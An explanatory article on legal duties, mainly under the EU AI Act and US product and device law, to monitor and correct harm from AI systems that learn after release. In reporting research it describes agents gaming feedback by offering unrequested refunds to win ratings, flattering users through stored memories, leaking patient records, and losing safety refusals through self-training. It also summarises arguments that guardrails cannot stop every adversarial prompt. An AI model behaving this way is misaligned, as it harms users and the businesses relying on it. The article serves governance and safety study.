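# Duties to monitor and correct harm from adaptive AI systems after deployment

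## How adaptive systems can cause harm without an identifiable defect

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release because it learns from use, stores memories of past interactions or is frequently retrained. The company that develops the system or puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses it in its own work is a deployer. If a medical practice buys an appointment assistant from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the practice is the deployer. Both may have legal duties to monitor the system after release and to correct it when it harms people.

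Duties to monitor and correct harm are easiest to apply when someone can find a defect, meaning a specific fault in a product's making, design or warnings that accounts for the harm. When a ladder collapses, for example, an engineer can look for a cracked weld. An adaptive system may have no comparable fault to find. It can cause emergent harm, which arises only in use, from the interaction between the system, its users and its setting, and which testing before release did not detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, uses an older term, the "responsibility gap", for part of this problem. Designers and operators cannot fully anticipate what a learning system will do, so it is unclear who should answer for it. Whether a duty to correct outcomes can work under these conditions depends partly on how the system's behaviour changes.

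### Four ways that behaviour changes after release

In the simplest case, the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, keep changing with use. A phone keyboard that retrains its word predictor on what its owner types does this on a small scale. Cursor does it commercially with its coding model, Composer. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, for factories whose production conditions change.

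A system can also change while its weights stay the same. Many assistants built on large language models store notes on past exchanges and retrieve them when they seem relevant. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an office assistant in a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, the assistant retrieves Patient A's records and copies them into its reply, even though, they write, "no single memory operation failed."

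A bank may retrain its fraud model every month on recent transactions, so that a purchase that passed in March sets off an alarm in April. Manufacturers often have to retrain their models too. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) analysed maintenance data from Bosch in which 25 product configurations appeared over five years, and the models that predict breakdowns had to learn each new one. Learning new configurations can make a model worse on the old ones that are still running, an effect known as forgetting. The factory can't avoid this by retraining from scratch on all the data, because the machines produce too much to keep.

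Finally, the model may stay the same while the conditions in which it is used change. A spam filter applies patterns it learned from emails that people have labelled. If its provider never updates it, the filter will keep treating the same email the same way, but spammers will change their wording and more of their messages will get through.

The EU's AI Act uses a narrow idea of adaptiveness. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) tie the word to self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change during use, so that it may give different results for the same inputs. The keyboard clearly qualifies. The office assistant probably does too, if its memory counts as part of the system, since Patient B's question would have drawn a different answer in the first week. The bank's retrained model fits badly because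 people decide when it changes, and the result looks more like a series of new versions than like self-learning. The untouched spam filter is not adaptive in any sense. The label matters little, though, because the Act does not require a system to be adaptive to count as an AI system.

A system that does not change after deployment still needs monitoring, because drift (a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers) can make it harmful. An experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues shows how easily the effects of drift can be confused with those of changes inside the system. They ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was nearing collapse and its email was growing more sensitive. Violations accumulated both for the agent with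 memory and for a version without it. A cumulative count can never fall, so the rising totals alone show little, but they do show that a rise cannot be attributed to memory without a memoryless version for comparison.

### Three kinds of defect and the stable product behind them

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect, which the American Law Institute set out in 1998 in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law. The definitions are reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect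 when the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect affects only the units that were made incorrectly, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a design or warning defect affects every unit sold.

Courts can require plaintiffs to identify a specific defect. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a three-month-old Ford pickup and said the rear axle had come loose and caused the crash. Ford said the crash had knocked the axle loose. A jury sided with Ledesma, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Under Texas law, the court wrote, "a specific defect must be identified by competent evidence", and a malfunction alone was generally not enough.

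All three definitions concern the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". The law firm Sidley likewise writes in *Product Liability Considerations for AI-Enabled Medtech* (2024) that each type of claim rests on the assumption that the defect was present when the product left the factory. This assumption fits poorly when a system develops harmful behavior six months later, and the difficulty is different for each kind of defect.

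Identifying a manufacturing defect requires a specification to compare the product with. The provider of a learning system specifies a training procedure and some goals, but not the individual answers, and a system that picks up a harmful habit from its users may be following the procedure exactly. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, describes the opposite problem in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. Developers write safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash". If the goal is the specification, every crash is a departure from it, and the developer is liable however carefully it designed the system, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". He would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect. The two readings suggest that comparing a system with its maker's intention is a poor test for defects,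 because the result depends on how the intention is worded.

Proving a design defect requires comparing the product's design with an alternative. An expert can crash-test two fuel tanks under identical conditions. A learning system's harmful behaviour, however, comes from both its original design and months of inputs. An alternative system would also have learned during those months, from users reacting to different outputs, and nobody can recreate that history exactly. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing in the trade publication CLM, reports that plaintiffs have started to avoid this problem by arguing that a system's inability to explain its decisions is itself the design defect. He recommends that defendants respond that a simpler, explainable model is not a reasonable alternative if it misses a tumour. Ramos thinks the plaintiffs' argument has force, and that courts have not yet settled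 how to treat behaviour that emerged after sale.

Warnings cover foreseeable risks. A provider can tell buyers that a system will change, but it cannot describe behaviour the system has not yet developed.

Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that existing product liability law can respond to AI's learning and iteration, especially alongside regulation of the kind that medical products already face. Izquierdo Grau (2026) explains in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that the EU's new Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, but gives little guidance on how to do so.

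### Harm with no fault to trace

Ordinary products can also hurt people without being defective. Open Casebook describes how Thomas Jenner drove into the Hammontrees' bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly. The law could consider whether the driver was responsible. An adaptive system may have no equivalent of a driver, and harm can build up in at least three ways without a faulty part.

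An adaptive system can become harmful through a long run of small updates that each seemed acceptable. Suppose a provider accepts any update that lowers a safety score by less than half a percentage point from the previous version, because its test cannot distinguish so small a drop from chance variation. Forty accepted updates could then lower the score by nearly 20 points. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let two small open models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had set. Every ten steps, they measured how often the models responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. Safety fell gradually, with no sudden drop at any one step. Nobody checked safety before accepting an update in these laboratory runs, so they show that such a decline can happen, but not how often it happens in products.

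Memory can produce the same decline without any change in the weights. In another of their tests, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at the start, but only 54.4% after three rounds of distilling lessons from its own software repairs. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a further mechanism, in which repeated summarising loses a little information each time until the stored version no longer matches the facts. Measuring that gap requires a reference record of what was true, kept from the time.

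Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide the best evidence that an assistant's memory can cause harm without any single stored item being at fault. They fed simulated office assistants about 4,000 harmless interactions. After every 200, they froze the memory and put the same 40 questions to the assistant and to the same model without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the model without memory had answered safely and the unsafe content matched something retrieved. In memory designs that search widely through old material, the violation rate typically rose to between 30% and 50% as the history grew. In a design that favours recent exchanges, it stayed at about 10–20%. The upward trend largely persisted when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The researchers chose questions likely to cause violations, so rates in real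 offices should be much lower.

Harm can also come from feedback, when a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. Shao and colleagues write the process as

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

where θᵢ is the state of the system at task i (its model, memory, tools and workflow), τᵢ is what it did, rᵢ is the feedback it received, and f is the rule for updating. What the system does today is thus an ingredient of what it becomes tomorrow. Designers usually choose f to maximise performance, and unless they add a term for harm, nothing in the loop pushes back against it. Their example is a customer-service agent that notices that refunds go with good ratings. It offers refunds nobody asked for, collects more good ratings, and becomes surer of the lesson. Every record in its memory is true. When they planted histories of this kind in the memories of leading 2025 models, across sales, service, medicine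 and finance, several of the models put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases.

Flattery may form a similar loop, in which a stored memory leads an assistant to give a flattering answer, the answer strengthens the user's view, and that view shapes the next memory. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step in 18 models, using cases where stored memories might lead an assistant to reinforce a user's biases, and found a median failure rate of 97%. It did not measure the later steps, which remain a plausible guess.

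Some harm is visible only across a population. Suppose a screening tool handles 100,000 qualified job applicants a year and wrongly rejects 10% of them. After a year of updates, it wrongly rejects 12%. That is 2,000 more people turned away, yet each rejection looks like the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found an effect that a user could similarly miss when looking at a single choice. A stored remark that a user is careful with money, or impatient, shifted the settings an agent chose in tasks where the remark was irrelevant. In scenarios built to provoke the effect, choices got worse in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories.

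Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Such reports do not help much in the hiring example, because the rejected applicants do not know they have anything to report. The paper also lists as an open problem how to count harm from one model that affects many people slightly.

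### What tests before release cannot cover

More thorough testing may not catch all of these harms. On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev about guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts an AI system will accept. The proof's stated conclusion is that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, meaning every input written to get round the rules. NIST presented the proof as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating.

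*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Its argument concerns the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". This statement is true of some forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, while there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can pad one with harmless text. If a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts, a program could search through all possible proofs, find that one, and print x. Writing the number n into this program takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proved statement. The checker therefore can never verify some truths about forbidden prompts.

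Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The proof does not seem sufficient for that conclusion. The unprovable truth is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, but would make the chatbot useless. In the same paper, Vassilev argues more simply and convincingly that no organisation has the resources to test every string that fits into a modern model. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten pieces.

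Counting is therefore enough to show that testing before release cannot be complete. Neither argument establishes how many prompts are dangerous, how often anyone will enter one, or how much harm would follow. The theorem applies equally to models that never change, and it covers deliberate attacks, whereas the office assistant and the refund agent went wrong in ordinary use. Based on the theorem, NIST recommends that defenders constantly attack-test their systems, continually update the guardrails, and recover quickly after a breach. These remedies are sensible, but a provider that follows them turns a fixed system into one that changes often, and so faces the problem of many small updates.

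*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, to systems that modify themselves. It concludes that no algorithm can certify in advance that a safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. This rules out a single method that works for every system and change, but a provider that permits only a narrow range of changes may still be able to check those.

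### Three questions inside the central one

If tests will miss some harms and no fault can be found afterward, whether a duty to correct outcomes can work becomes three separate questions, which may have different answers.

If an authority can require a change to a system without an identifiable defect, the order would aim to prevent future harm. The authority would have to justify it with a rate or pattern of harm. In cases like the hiring tool, a pattern is the only evidence that will ever be available.

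The memory experiments suggest that a provider may be able to find a change that works without knowing the cause of the harm. Comparing an assistant with and without its memory shows that the memory is causing harm, even if nobody can identify the note responsible. Switching the memory off removes that harm, but also the memory's benefits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects what the assistant has retrieved before it answers. It caught 97% and 98% of the memory-induced violations in their two simulated offices, but with many false alarms. Habits stored in a model's weights can't be switched off as easily as a separate memory.

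*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) examines how negligence and design-defect law can govern "where fault cannot be identified and assigned", and suggests that liability without proof of fault remains a workable path for AI. Even then, the job applicants would have difficulty obtaining compensation. A regulator could cite the 2,000 extra rejections in ordering the provider to fix the screening tool, but none of the 12,000 people wrongly turned away could show that their own rejection was one of the extra 2,000.

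## Who must monitor and correct, and from when

The hiring tool that came to reject 2,000 extra applicants a year would do the same harm in Lyon, London or Denver. Whether anyone has a legal duty to notice the harm and act on it depends on how the law classifies the tool, who controls it, where people use it and when its provider released it. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on these duties, but most of the relevant ones apply only from December 2027 or later.

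### What the system is and where people use it

The Act's duties to monitor and correct cover "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one. Other systems, which are the large majority, carry no monitoring duty under the Act. The European Commission (2025) says that when it drafted the law, it expected 85% of AI systems to remain unregulated.

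Of the systems described so far, only the hiring tool is clearly listed in Annex I or Annex III. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds and the phone keyboard are on neither list. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, so the bank's monthly retrained model isn't covered either. The medical practice's assistant is probably outside the duties as long as it only books appointments and drafts messages. If its provider sold it to recommend treatments, it could count as a medical device and be covered through Annex I.

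Even listed uses have an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, and the provider decides whether it applies. The Commission pointed to two safeguards in slides for national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The provider must document its reasons, and an authority can overrule the provider and fine it if it used the exception to get around the rules.

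The Act applies to any provider that puts its system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. An American recruitment firm that ranks candidates for a job in Lyon therefore has the duties even if its servers are in Denver.

### How the Act divides the work

Article 72 of the AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the provider, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's changes to the text. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The technical documentation includes a written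 post-market monitoring plan.

Providers collect this data to check whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 72 therefore does not require a count of harms as such. One requirement, in Article 15, does fit adaptive systems well. Providers of systems that keep learning must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. If the hiring tool learned from its own past rejections, its provider would have to look for that feedback loop. If the tool declined slowly without such a loop and still met its declared accuracy, the decline would be harder to describe as a failure to comply.

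The deployer's duties under Article 26(5) are narrower. It must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the authority.

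Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system does not comply with the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers the copies that deployers already have and, for software, can mean switching them off.

An employer must stop using the hiring tool if it presents a risk, even if no one has found a fault, whereas the provider must correct the tool if it does not conform. When a provider learns of a risk, Article 20 also requires it to investigate the causes and tell the authority about "the nature of the non-compliance", wording that presupposes non-compliance. Article 82 allows an authority to act against a system that complies and is still dangerous, but it does not settle what the provider must do on its own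 initiative.

Article 9 probably supplies most of the answer. It requires providers to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use, evaluate the risks that monitoring reveals, and adopt measures against them. A provider that watched wrongful rejections rise and did nothing would arguably breach Article 9, and that breach would be the non-conformity that Article 20 requires. On this reading, the law can require correction even when the tool has no defect, because the fault lies in the provider's failure to respond. This argument holds only if the provider has seen the harm or should have seen it.

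Detecting a small rise in a system's error rate takes data from both the provider and the deployers. Suppose 500 employers each use the system to screen 200 qualified applicants a year. If the rate of wrongful rejection rises from 10% to 12%, a typical employer wrongly rejects 24 people instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the provider can pool the figures, and it depends on employers to send them. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither sets a format or schedule, so a provider that wants regular figures would be wise to require them in its contracts.

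Record retention is another weak point. Providers and deployers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. An employer that deleted its logs after six months could not compare this year's rejections with last year's.

Many providers also build on a model that another company trained. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. For an adaptive system, the agreement should include notice of changes to the underlying model, because a provider will struggle to explain a sudden change in its monitoring figures if it doesn't know that its supplier replaced the model.

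### When a deployer becomes the provider

A company can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds a credit-scoring model for its own use. Article 25 also moves the provider's duties to a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use, or makes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before release) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

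The first provider then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to cooperate with the new provider by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

These rules were evidently written for cases where an engineer at the deployer changes the product. But a deployer can change an adaptive system merely by using it. If an employer's recruiters keep marking down applicants with career gaps and the tool learns to do the same, the employer's data caused the change, but the provider chose to let the tool learn from such data. Article 25 refers to a deployer that *makes* a modification, which seems a poor description of ordinary use. The better reading is that the provider remains responsible for learning that it built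 in, and that responsibility shifts only when the deployer deliberately changes the system, for example by retraining the model on its own files or removing a limit on learning. The text does not settle this question, and the answer would determine who has to pay for monitoring.

A company also needs to know which authority supervises it. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole supervision of most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office will also receive serious incident reports. National authorities supervise the other systems, as well as deployers that have no corporate tie to the provider. An AI company that sells a hiring tool built on its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office, while unaffiliated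 employers using the tool would answer to their national authorities. The Office and the national authorities would have to share information for either to understand the whole problem.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of them when it came into force on 27 July. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Only a handful of countries had notified the Commission of their single points of contact when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in July.

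Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. The duty to correct (Article 20) and the deployer's duty to monitor (Article 26) are both in Section 3, so neither applies yet.

The regulation also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template by February 2026. It must now publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let each provider fit monitoring to its own organisation. But two providers of similar hiring tools may then measure different things, which would make it hard for an authority to tell which tool is worse. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the guidance and the start of the rules.

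For products, part of the duty may come from laws other than the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 20. AI in machinery, such as a factory robot, now falls mainly under the machinery regulation rather than the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, including monitoring, by 2 August 2028.

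### A monitoring duty with nothing to monitor

The postponement left it unclear when Article 72, on the provider's monitoring, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, start to apply. Both are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), had listed that chapter among the rules with the general start date of 2 August 2026. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk.

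Read literally, the amended Act has imposed the monitoring duty since August. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, takes this view. It also finds that the amendment, which was meant to give companies more time, brought the duty forward by a year for AI in regulated products. The original Act gave those systems until August 2027 to meet all the obligations that come with their classification, while the new wording delays only Chapter III.

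The Commission disagrees. In slides from December 2025, it explains that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply before then, but they "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The slides concerned the proposal, but the same reasoning applies to the final regulation because it postponed the same three sections.

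Other sources reach the same practical result. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give December 2027 and August 2028 as the start of incident reporting. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and staff training as those authorities have enforced since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, from the law firm Reed Smith, gives the same list, which does not include monitoring.

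The Commission's reading is more convincing. Article 72 requires a provider to check its system against the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, which do not yet apply, so a provider monitoring today would have no legal standard to measure against. It would also be odd to require a plan more than a year before the guidance on how to write one. However, the slides do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice could in principle follow the literal text. Under either reading, a provider planning to sell a hiring tool in 2028 has good reason to start collecting data now, because it will want a baseline.

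### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to a high-risk system released before the relevant new date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". The bans on certain practices apply regardless. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply from 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design has not changed.

The exemption also covers copies sold later. According to the European Union's recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully reached the market. If a provider sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the Act's requirements. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Tech Policy Press that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely", according to Daily AI Bites'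 *EU AI Act delays create regulatory gray zone*.

The British government's guidance, *Introduction and scope*, explains that its tighter monitoring rules for medical devices cover every individual device that reaches the market or enters service after 16 June 2025, even if the model is older. A manufacturer that sold the same model before and after that date must follow two sets of rules. This is inconvenient, but it prevents manufacturers from avoiding the new duties by continuing to sell older models.

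The most important open question here for adaptive systems is whether gradual learning is a significant change in design. The natural meaning of "design" suggests that it isn't. In the notation used earlier, learning changes θ, the state of the system, while the designer chose f, the rule by which it updates. On that reading, a hiring tool could change greatly after its provider released it and still have exactly the same design.

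There is a reasonable argument for the opposite view. A recital of the original Act treats "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Under another recital, learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed before release. An older system never went through that assessment, so this exception does not cover its learning. Unplanned learning could then count as a significant change once it affects compliance. The difficulty is that the test depends on whether a change has affected compliance with requirements that the older system never had to meet.

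The first reading probably fits ordinary learning better, because Article 111(2) adds the words "in their designs", and the 2026 recitals repeat that the exemption lasts as long as the design stays the same. Replacing the underlying language model, or adding a memory to a system that had none, looks much more like a change of design. Monthly retraining by the same method on fresh data falls in between. If a provider makes many small changes, it would make sense to compare the current system with the one on sale at the cut-off date rather than with last month's version. Otherwise the exemption would survive any amount of change made in small enough steps. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which would be a good place to settle the question.

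Under the narrow reading, the AI Act can place a heavier burden on providers of older systems who correct harm than on those who ignore it. Suppose an exempt hiring tool grows steadily less fair, and its provider could fix this by adding a penalty for unfair outcomes to the update rule. That would change f, and if the change were significant, the provider would have to bring the whole system into compliance, including conformity assessment. If the provider let the tool drift, it would owe nothing under the Act, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, would still apply. A guideline stating that a change made only to reduce harm does not end the exemption would remove the problem, but there would be some argument over which changes qualify.

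### Monitoring duties in other fields

Older monitoring regimes handle some of these problems differently. The closest model for Article 72 is Articles 83 to 86 of the EU's medical device regulation (European Union, 2026, consolidated text). American rules are more scattered. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new duty.

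The entries for banks and Colorado below describe the bank guidance as regulators issued it in 2011 and the Colorado act as the state passed it in 2024. They show how each duty was designed and are not a guide to the law in late 2026. In 2025, Colorado postponed the act's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

| Regime | Who monitors | What they must look for | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
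| EU medical devices, Articles 83–86 | Manufacturer | Quality, performance and safety over the device's lifetime, with regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk class | Monitoring reveals a need for preventive or corrective action |
| FDA, medical devices | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions; the FDA can order further surveillance of some devices | A reportable event or an FDA order |
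| US bank guidance on model risk (2011) | The bank, even for models it buys | Whether the model still works as intended, including how its predictions compare with actual outcomes | Performance outside the limits the bank has set |
| Colorado's AI act (2024) | Mainly the deployer, with a yearly review | Unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing | Discovery of discrimination, which the deployer must report to the attorney general within 90 days |

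The medical device rules come closest to a duty to correct outcomes. A manufacturer must keep weighing its device's benefits against its risks and act when its data show a need to, even if every unit matches its specification. Its periodic reports must also include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the device. Regulators can use these measures of exposure to calculate the rate of reported harm per use or user. Article 72 does not require exposure data, though the Commission could add this requirement to its template.

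The bank guidance assigns monitoring and correction to the organisation that sees the results. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers defaulted and can compare those outcomes with the model's predictions. For models that change often, the guidance also recommends running the old and adjusted versions side by side and checking both against actual outcomes. An employer is less able to make these comparisons because it rarely finds out how well the people it rejected would have done.

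Colorado's act started from one kind of harmful outcome. It also explicitly excluded changes that a system made by continuing to learn from counting as a substantial modification, if the deployer, or a contractor acting for it, had planned for them in the first impact assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Europe's rule for new systems is similar, and both depend on someone having described the learning in advance.

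## Limiting what a system may change after release

To describe a system's learning in advance, a provider has to decide how much of the system may change, and how often.

### Locked, scheduled or continuous

A locked system, which the provider leaves unchanged after approval, is the easiest to vouch for because people use the same version the provider tested. In December 2024, when the FDA finalised its guidance on changes to AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

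Locking a system prevents it from improving. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give the example of ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In its manufacturer's evaluation, ContaCT found 87% of blockages. If the manufacturer could never update it, it would keep missing about 13%, even after new scans had made a better model possible.

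With scheduled updates, the provider retrains and tests the system every month or quarter and collects separate evidence on each version. Collecting that evidence can take longer than the schedule allows. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool wants to know whether a new version wrongly rejects 11% of qualified applicants instead of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 14,700 qualified applicants for each version. At 100,000 qualified applicants a year, that takes nearly eight weeks, so a provider that updates monthly will replace each version before it knows how well that version worked. Tests on stored applications are faster, but they miss harm that arises only in use.

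Continuous learning delivers improvements soonest, but no version lasts long enough for anyone to study it in use. Because the state θ keeps changing, the provider can only offer evidence about the update rule f, such as which data the system may learn from and which test blocks a bad update.

A regulator can't assume that newer versions are better. Feng and colleagues note that companies have sometimes changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their own products with them.

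### Approving changes before they exist

A predetermined change plan lists future changes, with tests and limits for them, so that a regulator can approve them together with the product. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept such plans for medical devices. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can make the changes listed in an accepted plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

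The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of the December 2024 text. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The guidance recommends a three-part plan.

The first part describes the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should state whether people or software will make each change, whether all devices will change together or each will adapt to its own hospital, and how often updates will come. The FDA accepts that updates could range from once a year or less to continuous. It will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go.

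The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing new versions. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance. If a new version can't meet it, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. Developers must not have access to the test data. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will protect a test set it reuses, since developers who see enough results can learn what passes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists criteria for returning to an earlier version (rollback) among the protocol's contents.

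The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two changes that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one update makes a heart monitor ignore very brief dips in its signal, and another lets it work with a cheaper sensor that records long dips as brief ones. A monitor with both updates could miss an emergency that it would have caught with only one of them.

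One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies the software detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets this condition can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs new authorisation before it can claim that the software makes them.

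If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction without showing that the change hurt anyone. The plan therefore supplies a specification to compare the system with, which learning systems otherwise lack. But a manufacturer can follow its plan exactly and still release a harmful version if the plan's tests do not measure that harm.

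### Europe's exemption for planned learning

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43(4) exempts changes that result from learning the provider planned in advance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the exemption covers changes to the system "and its performance" if the technical documentation records them. This year's amendments changed Article 43, but the recital explaining them, published on EUR-Lex, concerns paragraph 3 and does not mention paragraph 4.

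Because the exemption refers to performance, a provider probably needs to do more than write that its hiring tool "will learn from recruiters' decisions". That statement identifies the source of the changes but not their effect on performance. A provider would be safer stating a range, for example that the rate of wrongful rejections will stay between 8% and 11%, and showing how it will keep the rate there.

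The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the exemption, describes learning as automatic adaptation. That description doesn't fit a tool that staff retrain every month. Scheduled retraining can still avoid a new assessment, because a change that the provider planned for in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. The provider needs a written plan for both automatic learning and scheduled retraining.

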